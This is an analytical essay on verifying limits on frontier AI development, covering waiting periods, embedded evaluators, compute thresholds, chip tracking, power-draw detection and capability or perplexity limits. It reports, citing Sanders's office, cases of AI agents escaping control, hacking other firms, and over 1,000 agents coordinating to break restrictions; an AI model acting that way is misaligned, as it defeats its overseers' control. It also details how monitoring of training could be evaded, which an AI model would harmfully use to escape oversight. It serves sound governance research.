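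More detailed forecasting models give longer delays, because the lost time accumulates over many generations of AI and each late generation also delays its successors. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

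Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their result agrees with Lifland's but is not independent of it. They explain that the delay is short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the proposed 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

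Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but regards 14 days as useful practice. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. That is also an activity rule, but it would need the kind of accounting for chip-hours described above.

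### Evaluators inside the companies

Such rules are only promises unless someone examines the records. Amodei wants the law to require leading AI companies to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would check whether safety controls work as described. Anthropic has started doing this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR would have such access, and likened them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

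OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who stay at a company are well placed to observe how it uses its models, because they attend meetings and can look at records on any day. The company would find it harder to hide from them that it had switched copies of a model from customers to research between scheduled inspections. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, they could list every account that used the new model, compare the tasks with the commitment, and ask engineers about doubtful cases. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic already depended on internal data that outsiders could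 not see.

Evaluators can also learn about purpose. An evaluator may read the plan for a training run or hear a manager explain why it matters, which is the evidence a prosecutor would demand. But an evaluator, unlike a prosecutor, cannot compel anyone to produce it. Six people cannot follow everything in a large company, and staff who wanted to hide a project could keep it out of the meetings the evaluators attend.

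If a company helps define the scope of an audit, as OpenAI does, it may leave out the project that most needs checking. AI Safety Connect's signatories want auditors to set the scope themselves and to publish without the company's permission. They cite a list of minimum conditions for embedded evaluation signed by more than 200 experts.

### Why a rival government may not accept the same arrangement

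An American company can give METR's staff this access because it trusts them to keep secrets, and American courts can hold them accountable if they don't. Few companies would offer it to people sent by a foreign government. Someone with an employee's access to training code would learn much that is irrelevant to compliance, and could memorize a new method or copy files. Vaynman and Volpe describe this trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets in arms control.

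China's government could instead read METR's reports on Anthropic, but it would have little reason to rely on them. METR is an American organization, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from the acceleration study. A reader who already trusts METR can accept a conclusion without seeing this evidence, but a suspicious government may assume that the redacted evidence shows a violation. It would also have to consider that the US government might order a company to hide a military project from its evaluators.

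The two countries could try evaluators from third countries, or an AI auditor that reads the files and releases only short answers. An activity rule would suit such an auditor better than a purpose rule, because the auditor could use the records to answer a factual question such as "Did any agent with access to the training code use the new model before day 60?" The other country would still need to know that the records were complete, and that the company or its government was not running the same model on undeclared chips elsewhere.

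### The dispute over automated AI research as a red line

Under the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by sabotage, an activity rule would be a red line, and a state that crossed it could expect an attack. Hendrycks's example of such a line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In April 2025, MIRI argued that this line would fail because it comes too late, states can approach it in small steps, and rivals cannot monitor it.

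MIRI worries that a state could very quickly turn permitted software agents into a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's nuclear arsenal, and that the rival would have to notice and react in that short time. MIRI compares a series of small steps to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that no single step justifies a war. A government could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but the threat would be credible only if the government had already seen the violation that the inspections are supposed to reveal.

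In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that they expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. They also say deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means too little to serve as a threshold, but think governments could clarify a rough line by talking to each other. If talks failed, the other side would learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

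Developments since then support MIRI on the small steps. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within six months, with no single day on which the company clearly crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at a recursion, which they define as fully autonomous research. Part of their example arguably exists already, because a large company can have a thousand or more agents working on research at once. Anthropic was on the permitted side only because people still supervised Claude, and a nervous rival might draw the line at AI leading half the research.

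The evidence on timing so far is closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view. METR found that the pace at Anthropic doubled over many months, not days. But people still choose the research there, and the pace could change once they no longer do. Inspectors also couldn't work too slowly, because Claude's share rose so quickly that a team visiting once a year could have found almost no AI-led research on one visit and far more than a quarter on the next.

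The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because two rival states have no judge and each would interpret "fully automated" for itself. A vague word like "reasonable" works in a courtroom because a judge hears both sides, looks at the evidence afterwards and can be overruled on appeal. The cyber example also differs, because a blackout is a sudden event that both sides can see, while automation of research increases gradually inside a company. A government that learns where the line was only when its data center is attacked may retaliate rather than reconsider.

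Monitoring has improved since MIRI wrote, but mainly for people the companies choose to admit. MIRI would set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, where rivals could monitor compliance in practice. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier limits with wider safety margins, in case a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to stop.

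## Limits on the size of a training run

A limit on training size is one of these earlier limits, because it applies before there is a model for research agents to run on. Inspectors need to count the operations in a training run and make sure that nobody is running a larger computation on chips the inspectors don't know about.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate takes only two numbers:

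training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls this the standard formula. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, analysts count only the parameters used.

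The company is training 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so the run takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform 990 trillion operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose each one performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. Each chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 2,600 chips.

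### Where lawmakers and treaty drafters have drawn the line

Rahman lists the main legal thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the strictest detailed proposal, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Consequence of crossing it | Example run (9 × 10²⁴) |
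|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million | Below |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", safety evaluations | Just below |
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Advance report and approval | Above |
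| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Nine times over |

The same run is therefore illegal under the draft treaty but falls just below the EU's threshold for extra duties. If the company added two trillion tokens to its data, the total would rise to 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross that threshold, although the model would hardly be any more capable.

Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations would have to show officials all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The owners of many of these have published the parameters, so nobody can recall them, but a treaty could still stop people from improving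 them much.

The proposed ban starts slightly below the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was close to the best available in August 2025. This leaves a margin for better algorithms. The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced the naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

Under the draft, unauthorized development above the limits would also "be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a government intended, and a government caught with such a run couldn't defend itself by explaining what the model was for.

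### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to locate the hardware before they can monitor it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

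The example run needs only 2,600 chips, so a government could carry out a run nine times the proposed ban's threshold in a building that satellites might miss. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about 260 days, which is slow but possible.

Sales records and other documents help fill the gap. Epoch AI has tried to catalogue the largest AI data centers from public sources, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it identified hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the chips. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence services could trace more chips than a small group working from public sources, but the example run would need fewer than one in a thousand of those 4.5 million.

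New chips are easier to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, which leaves chips already sold as the main problem.

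The draft treaty would give states 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using faster, less precise arithmetic, a training run on 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the size at which training is banned.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for the chips' time. The 20,000-chip data center in the earlier example had 0.2 million unexplained chip-hours out of 14.4 million in a month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours are enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations, which is well below the banned level but 29 times the monitoring line. Four such months would total more than 10²⁴ operations.

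The lower the limit, the more of the chip-hours inspectors have to account for. They could leave about 5% of this data center's chip-hours unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations within the month, but only 0.05% if they had to rule out a run of 10²² operations.

An owner can account for chip-hours by showing that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would delay the constant exchange of results that a large training run needs, but could still carry text answers to customers. Inspectors could check the arrangement with existing network equipment, cameras and site visits, without reading code. The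 arrangement would hamper services that handle images or video, and new methods of training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

Dividing chips into groups of 128 with slow connections between the groups would help enforce a high limit on training operations more than a low one. In 100 days, one group can perform about 4.4 × 10²³ operations on its own. The slow connections would therefore make it hard to exceed 10²⁴ operations in that time, but each group could still carry out a run far above 10²².

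Inspectors can also detect training from its electricity use, which has a recognizable rhythm. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in telling training from inference and from work unrelated to AI, using the power draw of a single chip. A meter for the whole building needs less access to the owner's hardware. In the simulations behind *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, such a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a data center doing no training would set off nearly three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to judge longer periods as a whole. Over a full day, the meter detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

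In small-scale training, that disguise raised the computation needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. A cheat would therefore need roughly two to four times as many chip-hours, and would have to hide those from the accounts as well. However, there were no measurements from a real data center with many chips, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The alarm also doesn't show how large the run is, so inspectors would still have to find out whether it was a permitted small run.

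### Checking the declared computation

When inspectors check a declared run by repeating parts of it, a fairly small sample is enough. Suppose the company saves a copy of the model's parameters every hour, 2,400 times in 100 days, and has lied about 5% of those hours because the chips were doing something else. If inspectors repeat 60 hours chosen at random, the chance that they hit at least one false hour is

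1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

With a tenth as many chips as the company used, the checks would take them 25 days.

The obstacle is finding a place to repeat the training. The work involves the company's code and parameters, so both governments must trust that the computers there have no hidden flaws, including any built in at a chip factory. Scher and Thiergart estimate a development time of one to five years. Inspectors also need to know that the owner declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record hashes of all the cluster's traffic, much as in Cankaya's design, but so far exists only as a schematic.

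Drafters also have to decide which operations count. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an owner honestly declares a run of 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the rules accept such gaps without further checks, a cheat could use the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations for secret training and claim they were repeated calculations.

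The table shows how soon Scher and Thiergart thought the main methods could be ready, assuming that governments supported the work.

| Step | Within about a year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Registers, site visits, cameras, satellite images | Chips that securely report their location: 2 to 4 years |
| Accounting for time | Logs of chip use, slow connections between groups, switching chips off | Secure monitoring devices attached to chips: 2 to 5 years |
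| Checking declarations | Inspectors who read the code on site | Repeating parts of a run on computers both sides trust: 1 to 5 years |

The methods in the middle column need little or no new hardware, but many require giving inspectors more access. An inspector who reads the training code can answer most questions today, but would also see what the company most wants to hide. The new hardware would mainly let inspectors learn the same things while seeing less.

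### What a size limit misses

People who propose limits on the size of training runs know that size is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart settled for limiting size because they consider a direct ban on dangerous AI "currently intractable", but they think size is "unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy in the future". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because anyone with the formula can calculate it before training, when a model's abilities can't be confidently predicted.

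One problem with size limits is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, yet a size limit would treat the two alike.

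Computation at inference can also replace computation in training. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer. The effect is large in practice. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It adds that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

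According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold imposes any duty on inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) partly addresses this gap by arguing that if a model becomes dangerous only with huge amounts of inference, its owner will need a large data center for the inference too, which inspectors will already be watching.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the computation. With the same saving, a nearly as capable copy of the example model would take 2.7 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter of what the draft treaty allows. Nobody knows whether the saving would be as large for a modern general model. But the copy's total would not include the computation used to train the stronger model, and a company could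 use a stronger model trained before the treaty or in a country outside it.

A developer could also get around a limit on single runs by splitting the training. It could train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, stop, and continue with another 9 × 10²³ in what it calls a new run. The draft treaty would prevent this, because it treats the continuation as post-training and limits it to 10²³. Ten smaller continuations of 9 × 10²² would each stay within that limit. Inspectors would know about each one in advance, since it would need their approval, but they would have to base a refusal on the total rather than the size of any one run. *Beyond Training* mentions a proposal to count cumulative computation under the EU's law. Inspectors would then need a record of the earlier models behind every model, including any whose parts the developer had reused.

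The later runs matter most for automated AI research. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the example model, that would be less than 9 × 10²² operations, just inside the draft treaty's limit for existing models. Training on large sets of practice tasks can take much more, but the part of training that gives the clearest evidence of purpose may still be small enough to stay below a size limit.

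### How fast a limit goes out of date

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Training a model as good as the example, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations now, would take 3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ in two years, when the draft treaty would no longer forbid it.

Until recently, a common estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources, one of them Dario Amodei, that put the yearly fall at about three- to fourfold. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026, which includes post-training, was tenfold, with an 80% chance of its being between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the smallest run known to have reached each of many levels of ability. The median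 fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold.

If the compute needed for the example falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 10²⁴ after log 9 / log r years. It will reach 10²², below which the draft treaty doesn't require even a report, after log 900 / log r years.

| Yearly fall | Source | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ | Time until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
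| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 3.2 years | 9.8 years |
| 3× | Illustration above | 2 years | 6.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 11 months | 3 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 6 months | 1.7 years |

These rates are very uncertain. Companies often keep the size of their runs secret, so each estimate depends on few models. Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure ability. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who wrote the February analysis, says one of his earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods.

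A treaty that kept training runs small might also reduce what developers gain from each new idea, if improvements generally save more computation in larger runs. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer followed this pattern, needing 6.3 times less computation than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. But the largest of these experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the size at which the draft treaty's ban starts, so the pattern may not hold for runs that large.

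Automated research could raise the rates. If AI already accounts for much of Anthropic's faster progress, as METR believes, past rates may underestimate future ones. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work.

### What a size limit catches by mistake

Some large runs are harmless, such as those that train weather or protein models. Drafters can exempt such models, and Scher and colleagues would let officials allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions make the rule depend on purpose again. If a model is trained only on scans or driving videos, inspectors can check its stated purpose against the data. But a developer could also describe a general model as medical technology because its broad training data included medical textbooks, and that model would still be able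 to program.

A size limit also penalizes inefficiency. A company with old methods might use 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that is worse than a rival's model trained with 8 × 10²³, and the draft treaty would prohibit only the worse model.

As companies spend more on computation, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary products. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Lawmakers had based it on the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The EU's threshold determines which models get extra scrutiny, so the natural correction is to raise it and spare routine models. If a ban is meant to prevent a dangerous ability, its threshold has to be lowered over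 time, because that ability takes less computation every year.

The most harmful mistake would be to stop useful general models. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent the company in the example from training its new coding assistant, even if it had no researchers. The company could still sell its existing models, which Scher and colleagues regard as safe to use. When they wrote in November 2025, they hoped to stop development before AI could automate AI research. Claude now leads part of that research at Anthropic. A ban on large runs signed today would leave models like Claude in use, and Anthropic's researchers could keep working with them unless another rule stopped them.

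Barnett thinks controlling such models would be far harder than preventing their training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

### Lowering the line, and seeing a run early

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of thresholds reply that they need not stay fixed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

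Lowering the limit works only while inspectors can find runs of the forbidden size. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits are lowered. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people who might talk, and are much more numerous. If the agency lowered the ban threshold tenfold a year to match Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in two years. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s can complete a run of that size in a week, and a group of 16 is just small enough to avoid registration.

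For this reason Scher and colleagues combine the size limit with a ban on research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblowers. Even a rare success could matter a lot. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

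The defenders' better argument is that inspectors can detect large runs early. A developer has to assemble thousands of chips and keep them busy for months, so inspectors can object before the run has produced anything dangerous. If a power meter revealed the example run after one day, the chips would have completed 1% of the work, and the other government would have 99 days to respond. The warning time also shrinks as the limit is lowered. The same 2,600 chips would finish a run of 10²² operations in less than three hours.

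## Limits on what a model can do

A capability rule limits what a model can do, however many operations its training took. It would allow a weather model of any size, but might forbid a small general model trained with a clever new method.

### How a test score becomes a verdict

To limit what a model can do, drafters have to name an ability, choose a test and set a maximum score. They also have to specify when inspectors apply the test and what happens to a model that exceeds the maximum. Suppose the drafters fear models that can independently complete research tasks that take a skilled person a day. They commission 100 such tasks and keep them secret so that developers can't train on the answers. Inspectors test each model before its owner puts it into use, and the owner must delete any model that solves 50 or more.

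Luck affects the result. Suppose a model would solve 45% of all possible tasks of this kind, which is below the 50% limit. On a random sample of 100, its score will typically vary by about five either way (√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5), so it has about an 18% chance of solving at least 50 and causing a false alarm. A model that would solve 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 and avoiding the ban. With 400 tasks and a limit of 200, both chances fall below 3%, but experts would have to write 300 more day-long tasks and replace any that leaked.

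### Research thresholds at the AI companies

The leading companies already apply rules of this kind to themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name levels of AI research ability that require stronger safeguards. The companies revise these documents often, and the table gives the levels from versions published in 2025.

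| Company | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April) | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic (May) | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | AI progress speeds up so much that one year brings two years' worth at the average 2018–2024 pace |
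| Google DeepMind (September) | AI has already been speeding up AI progress substantially beyond past rates | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The companies mostly use sample tasks to measure whether a model can do a researcher's job. OpenAI has had models reproduce code changes made by its own engineers and enter machine-learning competitions. Google DeepMind has used research engineering problems on which METR had also tested human experts. Anthropic set tasks such as making a small training program run faster, but by February 2026 its model Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the entry-level threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of work on better tools could turn the model into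 a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Employees know the job well, but a rival government would hardly accept their opinion as proof of compliance.

Anthropic measures acceleration with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It introduced this method when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, according to the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic drew a line through the scores of its best earlier models, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only about one point above it. A single high score might be the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump, and it takes several more models to find out which.

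Even a long study may not settle whether progress has doubled. METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the old pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so a company with that result could be above or below a limit of two. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

How much a model accelerates research also depends on the company using it. The same model would speed up research more at a company with plenty of chips for experiments than at one with few. Nobody can measure the speedup until the faster research has taken place, and by then a rival may think it is too late to respond. Thresholds based on sample tasks suit inspectors better, because inspectors can set the tasks before the company starts using the model.

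### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would turn a capability rule into criminal law. Congress has not passed it. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

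The bill, S. 5493, also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

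A developer's intentions don't matter under this wording, so a company could not defend itself by pointing to its paying customers. But the wording would probably make many existing models illegal. Del Schlangen made this criticism in November in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoting the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen grants that people could argue over whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

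The criticism of the wording is sound. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that automation. The definition of superintelligence may also cover current models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman is right, Astra matches human performance on a broad range of tasks, which is enough to meet the bill's definition, although most people use "superintelligence" for something well beyond that.

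Covering the most advanced current models suits the sponsors, who want to pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office points to recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one case, it says, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay work that outran their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. (Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.) Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance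 for risk.

These incidents are a strong argument for outside control of powerful models, but a weaker one for singling out this particular trait, because an agent can break into a computer without being good at AI research. A company can't escape a broad ban by staying just below a published score, as it could with a precise one, but a broad ban creates uncertainty for everybody else. The sponsors' summary includes no test or score, although people could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

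The new department would review companies' plans before development and approve models before public release, so it could supply the missing tests. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company keep a model after changing it. Removing a model's ability to do AI research without ruining it as a coding product would be difficult, because AI research and coding overlap so much. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and in November he suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

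### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that requires no research tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers take text that the model has not seen and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the model's loss:

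loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 5%. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, so the average loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The perplexity is e², or about 7.4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

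OpenAI published its own results for the first time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity (loss) of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki wants companies to promise not to cross common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. He does not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports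 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Loss is attractive to inspectors because they can measure it easily at any point in pretraining and, since it usually falls smoothly, estimate its later values. It also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation for this reason. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, so they would not reach the threshold in California's law.

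Inspectors would need to standardize the measurement before comparing two companies. Models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model averages four characters per token and has a loss of 2 nats per token, while another averages five characters and has a loss of 2.5. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, but both lose half a nat per character and predict the text equally well. Drafters could specify loss per character, but they would also have to choose the text, because a model may predict forum posts well and computer code badly. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this kind of measurement problem explains the shape of OpenAI's curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

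### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One drawback is that loss describes the model before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The table applies two hypothetical limits to them.

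| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index | If models may not go below a loss of 0.89 | If models may not score above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Banned |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Banned |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Banned | Allowed |

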